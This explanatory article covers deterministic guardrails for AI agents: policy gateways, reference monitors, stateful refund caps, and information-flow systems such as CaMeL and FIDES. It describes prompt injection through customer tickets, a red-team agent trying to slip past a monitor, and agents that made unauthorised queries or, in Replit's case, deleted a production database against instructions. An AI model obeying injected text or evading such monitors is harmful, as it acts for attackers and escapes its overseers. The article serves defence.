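# Deterministic Controls for AI Agents: Guardrails, Observability, Audit and Recovery

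## Why agents vary between runs, and what a control plane does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. A person gives it a goal, and the model works out the steps. It may search a database, read the results and then decide to send an email. Because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, rather than following a path an engineer wrote beforehand, the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. Companies that let agents touch money, customer records or production systems have responded by surrounding them with ordinary, predictable software. This software checks proposed actions against fixed rules, limits what the agent can reach, keeps records, and restores systems to a good state when something goes wrong.

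### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function or service with named arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The harness sends the model its standing instructions and the user's task, and the model replies with one or more tool calls. The harness runs them and returns the results, and the model then makes further calls or writes its final answer.

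The model outputs a tool call and the harness executes it, so other code can intervene between the two steps. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes how developers can run their own code before and after almost every tool call to inspect the call and return a decision. A control point is a place where software or hardware holds an action and checks it against policy. A policy is a machine-readable rule that allows an action, refuses it or sends it to a person.

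Suppose a shop runs a support agent with tools to read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds, send email and query a database. Refunds of up to $100 per order go through automatically, and larger ones go to a person. A customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived broken. On one run, the agent looks up the order, refunds $80 and sends an apology. On another run with the identical ticket, it might first email the customer to ask for a photograph, or add $25 for shipping and request a $105 refund. All three responses are sensible, but the $105 refund exceeds the shop's limit for automatic refunds.

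### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Yagubyan left it at 1.0, the default at most providers, and ran six models on 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference came from the model. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order, with pairs of runs scoring 0.87 on average, where 1 is an exact match. The arguments they passed to the tools were less consistent, scoring 0.69, and 0.52 on vaguely worded requests.

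Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments harmless because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. Much of the variation was as minor as "Alice" versus "alice". It may be harmless for the tasks tested, but in a refund call the amount is an argument, and the shop's rule depends on it. The models tested are also old now (they include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

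At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle the output should then repeat, but computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests that a server handles together). In one of their examples, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the chosen word changed. The text after that word can then change too. For the least stable model, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in a common 16-bit number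 format, and zero in a 32-bit one. The contest has only 30 problems, so three answers can move the score by ten points.

Customers of a commercial service can get different answers even when nothing visible about the service has changed. In September 2025, Horace He attributed this to fluctuating server load, which changes the batch size. His explanation appeared in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, and Willison (2025) summarises it in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The laboratory also published replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size, and with them a small open model repeated its output exactly. An operator who controls the whole server can therefore get repeatable output. Less demanding fixes help only partly. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, recomputed the model's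 last layer at higher precision whenever the leading candidates were close. Exact agreement between two 16-bit formats rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight and above.

In agents, these small differences compound over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repairs. At temperature zero, one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten identical evaluations, and temperature zero did not reduce the spread compared with ordinary sampling in any configuration they tested. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reported more mixed results from a much smaller test of 20 questions, each run five times. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated a single sequence of actions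 per question, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences. A low temperature is worth trying, but it is not reliable enough to serve as the basis for a safeguard.

Providers also change the model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates and replaced low-level code among the reasons commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs, and recommends using a frozen model version where the provider offers one.

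Agents also vary between runs because the world they act on changes. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that web pages change between runs and services return different responses. Live websites add personalisation, rate limits and experiments that show different visitors different pages. In the shop, the parcel may have arrived since the last run, or a colleague may already have refunded the customer. Even a perfectly repeatable model would, and should, act differently in either case.

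### What repetition does to a success rate

This variation matters at scale, as two hypothetical examples show. If an agent does a task correctly on 90% of runs, the chance that it gets eight runs in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them break a rule, that is ten violations a day.

In the first calculation, success on all *k* runs equals the single-run rate to the power *k* only if the runs are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) states. The rate must also belong to one task and not be an average over easy and hard ones. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. The fifth power of that rate is about 0.5%, but the agent solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, because some tasks were easy enough for it to solve nearly every time. If an agent averages 90% over many tasks, the share it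 does correctly eight times out of eight can be anywhere between 43% and 90%. The second calculation needs neither condition, because ten is the average number of breaches however they cluster.

Newer models still vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. Consistency stayed low for all the models, even though accuracy rose a good deal over the two years of releases studied. They used one harness for each of their two benchmarks, and other harnesses might do better.

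Newer results vary by model and type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage analysis over three attempts. If GPT-6 Astra got a "stop" task right once, it got it right all three times. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got the same task right in all three attempts, and their failures recurred, which shows that an agent can be consistently wrong.

How much unreliability is tolerable depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant with that review but unacceptable on its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore calls for repeated runs, with minimum results set in advance and the rate of rule-breaking reported separately from the success rate.

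### Why an instruction enforces nothing

Writing the shop's refund limit into the agent's instructions would not guarantee that the agent follows it. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, discusses nearly the same $100 rule in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. He says that if the rule exists only in the prompt, it "remains an instruction". Basu sells software for enforcing such rules, but his point follows from how a model works. The instruction is text in the model's input, alongside the ticket and the order record, and input text can only change the probabilities of what the model writes next. A clear instruction may make an unapproved $105 refund very unlikely, but the agent can still call the refund function, and no other software checks the amount against the limit before the refund is paid.

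Making agents less likely to break rules is still worthwhile. Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models broke the rules of a simulated customer-service desk far less often than older ones, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They also cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Many teams still rely on text. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that configure automated builds in the same ecosystem. Madatha calls this finding only indicative, because the program that searched the files was fragile and found just 31 genuine cases.

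### What "deterministic" means for a control

A deterministic control returns the same decision whenever the proposed action, the recorded state and the policy version are the same. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) defines the control layer around a model in much the same way and adds that engineers can replay its decisions. Madatha builds such controls from ordinary, testable code and also argues that a non-deterministic component can never be a trustworthy control for another one, though the definition does not depend on that claim.

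The right verdict depends on recorded state as well as the action. If the support agent requests a $60 refund and later requests another $60 on the same order, the two calls are identical, but the shop's rule should allow the first and send the second to a person because it would bring the total to $120. Checking each call alone would allow both.

Determinism doesn't make a rule correct either. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a limit on refunds of "$500 or less", but its sample policy tests whether the amount is below 500. The policy would reject a refund of exactly $500 every time. Because a mistake of this kind repeats, one well-chosen test exposes it. A fault that appears at random in one run in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand tests.

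The agent remains as variable as before. Basu describes "predictable boundaries around nondeterministic execution", and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) calls the same idea a Deterministic Envelope, in which designers decide where the model may vary and where the process has to return to a controlled state. The support agent may word its emails freely and take its steps in any order, but when it tries to issue a refund, fixed code compares the amount with a limit. The agent can still refund $80 to a customer who was owed nothing, because the code checks only the amount.

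### From routers to agents

The term "control plane" comes from networking, where engineers divide a router's work in two. The data plane forwards packets, and the control plane works out their routes. From about 2008, software-defined networking moved the control plane out of individual devices and into a central controller. Cloud platforms adopted the same division. In Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014 to manage programs across many machines, the control plane assigns programs to machines, which run them.

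IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* applies the networking terms to agents, which run tasks and use tools in the data plane while the control plane above them sets the rules. The analogy is loose. A router's control plane stays off the path of the packets, but IBM describes an intermediary that enforces permissions before each action runs. In a network, a filter in the data plane would do this. Commercial usage is also broad. IBM includes deploying agents and routing requests, while Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* separates managing and governing agents from building them and from embedding them in business workflows. In the narrower sense that matters for control, the control plane is the part of a system that decides which actions may happen and records the decisions, separate from the part that does the work. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock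 AgentCore is now generally available* announced such a product in March 2026, in which a gateway checks tool requests against policies kept outside the agent's code. AWS specifies that this covers the tool traffic routed through the gateway.

A control plane has four jobs, which are to prevent, observe, prove and restore. In the shop, it prevents by holding the $105 refund until a person confirms it. It observes by keeping a trace, the time-ordered record of a run, so that staff can see why the agent asked for $105. To prove to an auditor or an angry customer what happened, it needs an audit log protected so that later changes are visible. It restores by returning data, agent memory, credentials and configuration to a trusted state, one that somebody has verified as free of the fault, and by offsetting actions that can't be undone, such as an email already sent.

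Engineers disagree about which of these jobs matters most and where to place controls. Some rely on fixed rules that check every tool call before it runs. Others argue that a call can look harmless on its own, and would track where its data came from so that text in a stranger's ticket cannot affect where customer records go. A third group prefers to limit what the agent can reach, since an agent without access to the payments database cannot damage it. Critics of all three approaches argue that rules cannot foresee enough cases, and that a capable model or a person should judge the action in context. Advocates of observability start by watching what agents do, because they believe nobody can control what they cannot see. People who answer to regulators and courts value a record only if outsiders can check it without trusting the company that kept it. Engineers who expect every safeguard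 to fail at some point focus on undoing what the agent has done.

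## Fixed rules checked before each action

Engineers who favour fixed rules want ordinary code, rather than a model, to make the final decision on every tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted actor and to put the controls between it and its tools, since the model depends on other software to run its calls.

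Checking fixed rules before each action requires few assumptions about the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works even if the model fails to recognise an attack, ignores its security instructions or reasons badly about the rules. If the shop's support agent misreads a ticket or follows a stranger's instructions, the $105 refund still needs a person's approval. A better model will make fewer bad requests, but the limit applies however good the model is.

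### The reference monitor

James P. Anderson described this design in a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force. His reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Anderson required that the system invoke the monitor on every access, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

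Several common ways of controlling agents fall short of these requirements. An instruction in the prompt fails the first requirement because it doesn't check the agent's actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes a related distinction between voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine itself and may skip the call, and enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine before it runs. Checks inside the agent's own code may fail the second requirement, since an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them. Using another language model as a judge fails the third because nobody can yet analyse a large model completely.

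AWS accepts that checks inside each tool are more robust than prompts, but says they become hard to audit once the security logic is spread across many tools and services. A single checkpoint outside both the agent and the tools gives auditors one place to look.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor limited to watching a run and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a run breaks at an identifiable moment and cannot repair afterwards. "Refunds on an order never exceed $100 without approval" is a safety property, because the monitor can identify the call that would break it. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property. The monitor cannot enforce it, because a run with no reply so far may still produce one, and blocking calls cannot make the agent reply.

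*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further limit for policies that compare several runs. The shop might want its replies to one customer to stay the same whatever another customer's records contain. No single run can reveal a breach, because detecting one requires comparing the reply with the one the agent would have written if the records had been different. A monitor can only approximate such a policy, for example by refusing to let the agent read both customers' records in one run.

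### One check, step by step

Documentation from AWS for its AgentCore service works through a case close to the shop's. An agent asks to refund $450 on order 12345, and the rule allows one named user to make refunds below $500. The check has five steps:

1. The gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, holds the call. The refund service has received nothing yet.
2. The gateway reads who is asking and what they want. It takes the user's identity (the principal) from a signed login token, the action from the name of the tool, and the amount and order number from the arguments of the call.
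3. The policy engine evaluates every rule against the request. In Cedar, the language AWS uses, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it, and the engine refuses a request that no rule permits. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference.
4. The engine returns its verdict. Here the user matches and 450 is below 500, so the gateway passes the call to the refund service.
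5. The gateway logs the decision. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) states that this happens automatically.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but the shop also needs a third result, "ask a person". Developers can add it by refusing a call until the record contains an approval. In an example from AWS, the gateway permits a sale of shares only if, within the previous hour, somebody approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. An agent whose call is refused can request approval and try again.

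The second step combines the identity in the login token, which the model cannot alter, with arguments that the model writes. AWS gives an example of a rule that refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and in the sample code the order date is one of those arguments. If the model supplies the wrong date, the engine will apply the rule correctly but to the wrong date. It would be better for the gateway to look up the date in the shop's order records.

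FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, follows the same sequence with two additions. It verifies the user's credentials inside the policy engine, so a compromised agent cannot pose as someone else. Before evaluating a proposed call, it also waits until its record includes every event that led to the call. Agents often do several things at once, so the record can be incomplete when a call is proposed, and a decision based on it could be wrong.

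### Why the refund cap needs history

Suppose the support agent requests a $90 refund on an order, sees no confirmation, and requests it twice more. Each call passes a limit of $100 per call, but together they would pay out $270. As with the two $60 refunds earlier, the rule has to know what the shop has already refunded:

```
when the agent proposes refund(order, amount):
    if amount is zero or less:
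        refuse

    committed = total of refunds on this order,
                both paid and in progress

    if committed + amount is 100 or less:
        add this refund to those in progress
        allow
    otherwise:
        ask a person

when the payment service reports that a refund failed:
    remove it from those in progress
```

The first request brings the total to $90 and goes through. The second would bring it to $180, so it goes to a person, and so does the third.

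Refunds in progress must count toward the total because agents can make calls in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, makes it refuse the third. For the same reason, the shop's software must calculate the total and record the new refund as one indivisible operation. Otherwise it could check two refunds against a total of zero and allow both.

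The rule must also cover the right period. Dogwood, the AWS language in that example, evaluates such rules over what AWS calls a policy session, a group of related calls through the gateway. If the shop started a new session for every ticket, the total would reset to zero when the same customer wrote again the next day. A cap that applies for the life of the order should take its total from the order's payment record. Even a language that keeps no record of earlier calls can then enforce the cap, if other software supplies the total with the request.

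### A general form for these rules

Kaptein and colleagues express all such rules as one kind of function. They write a policy as

```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

`A` is the agent, together with what the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner and purpose. `P` is the path so far, meaning the run's completed steps with their inputs and outputs. `s*` is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output because it has not run. `Σ` is the shared state, which holds facts from across the organisation that may not appear in the agent's path. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

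For the shop's second $90 refund, `A` is the support agent, `P` contains the first refund, and `s*` is the call for another $90 on the same order. `Σ` would contain any refund another agent had issued on that order. The policy returns 1 because the refund would certainly break the cap.

Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, even though its output is a probability. Otherwise, an auditor who reran a past decision on the same inputs might get a different score and could not use the log to verify that decision.

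They then show that access control is a special case. In its usual form, it gives each agent a list of permitted types of action:

```
π_access(A, P, s*, Σ) = 0  if the type of s* is on the list for A
                        1  otherwise
```

This version does not use the path, the shared state or the input of the proposed action. It can permit the support agent to issue refunds, but it cannot express the $100 limit, which requires the input of `s*`, or the cap on the total, which also requires `P` or `Σ`. Prompts evaluate nothing, so they do not fit the formula.

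The claim about access control holds because a function can ignore some of its inputs. Treating the output as a probability is harder to justify. One example policy scores an external message by dividing the level of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed by the highest level on the scale. Level 3 out of 4 gives 0.75, but nothing shows that three quarters of such messages would be violations. The formula for combining policies multiplies the chances that each one is satisfied, which is correct only if the policies are independent. Two violation scores of 0.5 combine to 0.75 even when both policies react to the same fact.

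Kaptein and colleagues present a concept without experiments, and they list calibrating risk among the open problems. They also expect most real policies to return only 0 or 1, in which case no calibration is needed and the engine flags an action whenever any one policy does. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps taken and whether a person has approved the action, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path before each action. The shop would need one running total per order.

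### What the policy languages can express

Policy languages differ mainly in how much they let a rule refer to the past, and richer rules are usually harder to analyse. Cedar is one of the simpler languages. AWS left out loops and stored state so that every evaluation finishes quickly and software can translate the rules into mathematical formulas. A tool can then prove facts about every possible request without relying on test cases. In one example, a rule permits refunds for customers in both the gold and platinum tiers. No customer can be in both, so the tool reports that the rule will never permit anything.

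The same analysis shows what a change to a rule would do. In an AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, which the old version refused. The tool marks the new version as more permissive, even though it is longer and looks stricter. This comes close to meeting Anderson's third requirement for the rules themselves, though it cannot find every mistake. The sample policy that refuses a refund of exactly $500 contains no contradiction, so a search for contradictions would not flag it.

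Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. Palumbo and colleagues group it with Cedar among systems that base decisions on identity, group membership and the attributes of a resource, with little or no memory of earlier events. Progent and AgentSpec are designed for agents. Progent controls an agent's privileges one call at a time, and AgentSpec provides a small language for writing constraints on a running agent. Sources disagree about how much the rules in these two tools can depend on earlier events. Sistla and colleagues class both tools as stateless. Palumbo and colleagues place them in a group that includes constraints on sequences of events, but say neither can follow a chain of causes from one event to the next.

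AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to extend Cedar with rules that depend on past events. A Dogwood rule can check whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values occurred, and what the values add up to. InfoQ reports that rules using these features cannot use Cedar's formal analysis, and that AWS created a separate language for this reason. AWS also plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Schneider's result implies that refusing calls will not be enough to enforce them.

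FORGE uses Datalog, a language developed for querying databases. Its rules operate on a graph in which each message, tool call and result points to the later events it may have influenced. Datalog allows recursion, so a rule can follow these links through any number of steps. One of the test policies lets an agent query a drug database only if an approval for that agent's session is among the events that may have influenced the query. Datalog always finishes with a single answer on a finite set of facts, but it has no built-in support for time, so an hourly limit would need extra bookkeeping with timestamps.

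Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed largely at Google DeepMind, attaches sensitivity labels to files and updates the labels as data moves. Its rules do not yet cover counts or rate limits.

| Language | A rule it can express | Analysis before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Allow this user to make refunds below $500 | Proofs that cover every possible request |
| Dogwood | Allow a sale only after an approval in the past hour | None for rules about history |
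| FORGE's Datalog | Allow a query only if an approval led to it | Searches for contradictions and redundant rules, not always complete |
| Tether | Allow an upload only if no sensitive data has flowed into the file | Machine-checked proofs over runs of any length |

If the shop's payment system already keeps a reliable total for each order, Cedar is enough, and the shop can still analyze its policies formally. If only the gateway has a record of what the agent has done, the shop needs a policy language that can track earlier actions.

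### Rule engines from AWS and Microsoft

AWS sells its engine as a managed service. Once an operator attaches a set of policies to an AgentCore gateway, the gateway blocks everything the policies do not permit. Before accepting the set, AWS analyses all the policies together and rejects them with an explanation if it finds certain logical errors. The gateway also removes any tool that the policies would refuse in every case from the list the agent receives.

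Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model draft it in Cedar. Deterministic software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments, and looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. A person still has to confirm that the rule does what the administrator intended.

Adding Dogwood makes the engine depend on an event log as well as the rules. AgentCore supports the language, but the interpreter that AWS released as open source is only for exploring and testing it. According to InfoQ, anyone who builds a production system around the interpreter needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a separate history for each customer. Even a five-line rule can produce the wrong decision if the log is wrong, and the log is far harder to verify completely than a function that reads one request.

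Microsoft's engine, the Agent Governance Toolkit, is open-source software that operators install themselves. Siddique's *Running AI Agent Governance on AWS, No Azure Required* explains how to run it on Amazon's cloud. He describes a layer that intercepts every tool call, network request and message between agents before it takes effect, and applies policy in less than a millisecond. He also says the toolkit covers all ten main risks to agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Covering a risk may mean only that the operator can write a rule about it. Operators who install an engine themselves are also responsible for Anderson's second requirement, that the agent can't change the engine or its policies.

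### What FORGE and Tether showed

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy refuses never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives facts that correctly describe what happened. Under these conditions, the guarantee follows from the design and requires no assumption about the model. Whether they hold depends on the installation, and Palumbo and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover actions that bypass the software FORGE instruments.

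Their experiments compared FORGE with instructions in prompts. In one, a team of agents looked for links between drugs and health problems, and each agent needed approval before querying a government drug database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries across 15 trials with prompts alone, and none with FORGE. When FORGE blocked an agent, it read the explanation, obtained approval and tried again. The team reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 seconds without it.

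A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by tools tries to redirect the agent. When the user's request was repeated after each batch of tool results, 14.1% of attacks still succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Some of the remaining successful attacks involved the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this set-up. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, so the attack rate without FORGE is weak evidence about current models.

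The checks themselves were fast. With 32 agents running at once in a simulated airline service desk, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds including the agent's side of the exchange. Both are far shorter than a call to a language model. Most of the delay in the drug experiment came from agents having to seek approval and repeat their queries.

A coding agent can run any command, and the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. Rules about named tools don't solve this problem, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It records which files the command reads and writes and where it tries to send data, then checks these effects against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them. In Sistla and colleagues' main example, an agent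 uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and then uploads it again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, even though the two upload commands are identical.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved general properties of the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing refusal. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory if none is there when the run starts. These proofs cover sequences of permitted actions of any length. A language model helped write them, which doesn't weaken them because Lean accepts a proof only if each step is valid.

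The proofs apply to Tether's simplified description of what a command did, and separate software must produce that description correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested that software with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. On ten tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers repaired gaps in the tracing. These test results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a proof.

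Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Fifty of the 74 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which many operators would want to block anyway. They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews proposed commands, on the same runs. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they gave it the policy in writing, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, a lower rate than Tether's, but caught 89.2% of the harmful ones.

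These figures somewhat overstate Tether's performance, because Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, and they refined the policy against traces from the benchmarks. A policy for an unfamiliar workplace would probably produce more errors at first. They also estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgment about the content of the agent's work. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file it has permission to edit, and a rule about reading, writing and uploading files cannot distinguish that from a useful change.

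## Tracking where data came from

Most of the fixed rules described so far depend on a call's name, its arguments and the agent's earlier actions. Two calls can match on all of these but differ in who prompted them. Suppose the support agent emails today's orders to an outside address. This is routine if a member of the shop's staff asked the agent to send them to the shop's accountant, but it is a leak if the idea came from a stranger's ticket. Telling these cases apart requires provenance, the record of where data came from and what it has influenced. FORGE uses provenance in its rules about which events led to a call. Other engineers want to go further and build agents whose actions untrusted text cannot choose at all. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places this work in a tradition dating back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 research on secure information flow.

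The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. A language model receives its user's request and the data as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. If it follows the hidden instructions, the agent uses its user's permissions to act for the attacker. Trained detectors catch some of these attacks, but they have an error rate.

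### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels all the data an agent handles, much as Tether labels files, and updates the labels as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for trust and another for secrecy. The trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. When an agent mixes data, the result takes the stricter label on both counts:

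```
label(result) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

trusted ⊔ untrusted                 = untrusted
{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ⊔ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}
```

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Costa and colleagues treat a model's output as if everything in its context had influenced it, because nobody can say precisely which parts did.

Before a call that has consequences, a policy engine compares the labels with what the call would do. One policy permits the call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. Another, for calls that send data out, permits the call only if every recipient may read the data. The system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an outgoing message if it meets either condition. Staff can then deliberately send the orders to the accountant, and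 the agent can send text to a customer who was already entitled to read it.

Suppose a staff member asks the agent to handle a new ticket, and the ticket contains a request to email the shop's order list to an outside address. The model follows it:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member gives the task | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
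| Agent reads the ticket | Untrusted; customer and staff | Untrusted; customer and staff |
| Agent fetches the order list | Trusted; staff only | Untrusted; staff only |
| Model proposes the email | Untrusted; staff only | Engine refuses the call |

The email fails both conditions, because untrusted text was in the context when the model decided to send it and the recipient is not on the staff. But the engine would now also refuse an ordinary reply to the customer, since everything the model writes carries the "staff only" label. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, try to avoid such refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

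### CaMeL: the plan comes first

Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that developers split an agent's work between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, adds labels to this split. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

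1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
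4. The interpreter stores every value with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If the shop's staff member asks for a reply giving the status of the customer's order, the plan might be:

```
ticket = read_newest_ticket()
number = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
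order  = look_up_order(number)
send_email(to=ticket.sender, body=order.status)
```

The request for the order list now has no effect, because no line of the plan fetches the list and the privileged model never reads the ticket.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that even when the plan is fixed, injected text can change the inputs to the planned calls. Here it might cause the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The interpreter would then label `order` as readable only by that customer and the staff, and a policy that compares recipients with permitted readers would block the email. The value `number` also stays untrusted, because the quarantined model's answer inherits the ticket's label. *SPA* (2026), a later system that also plans first, applies the same rule so that an attacker cannot use the quarantined model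 to turn untrusted text into a trusted value.

Because the whole plan exists before anything runs, software can also check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and test every path through them. They can therefore require liveness properties, such as that the agent eventually closes or escalates every incident it opens. When a plan fails a check, the checker returns the path that caused the failure, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker will sometimes reject a safe plan.

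### How FIDES differs

The planning model in FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time instead of following a complete plan. It receives results as they arrive, except for data with a stricter label than its context. The software stores that data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. For a ticket, the model might receive the arrival time and a variable name in place of the text. It can pass that name to a tool or a quarantined model, and its own context stays trusted.

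The model may also open the variable. This puts the text into the model's context and makes that context untrusted, so later calls with consequences will fail the trust check. CaMeL's privileged model cannot open variables, though it can write branches into its plan beforehand.

Costa and colleagues add an intermediate option, in which the planning model can send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the ticket reports a damaged item. The label on the answer records its type as well as its origin, and the operator can let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no. An attacker might still make the answer wrong, but a single bit is too small to carry a new instruction, so the attacker can only influence which of the already planned actions the agent takes.

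Costa and colleagues proved that this kind of tracking can stop secret data from flowing directly to places where outsiders can see it. Their proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the sequence of actions. They argue that preventing such inferences would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps through which information could escape its tracking, both inside its restricted language and in the ordinary code around it. They propose instead a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs about its interpreter.

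### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

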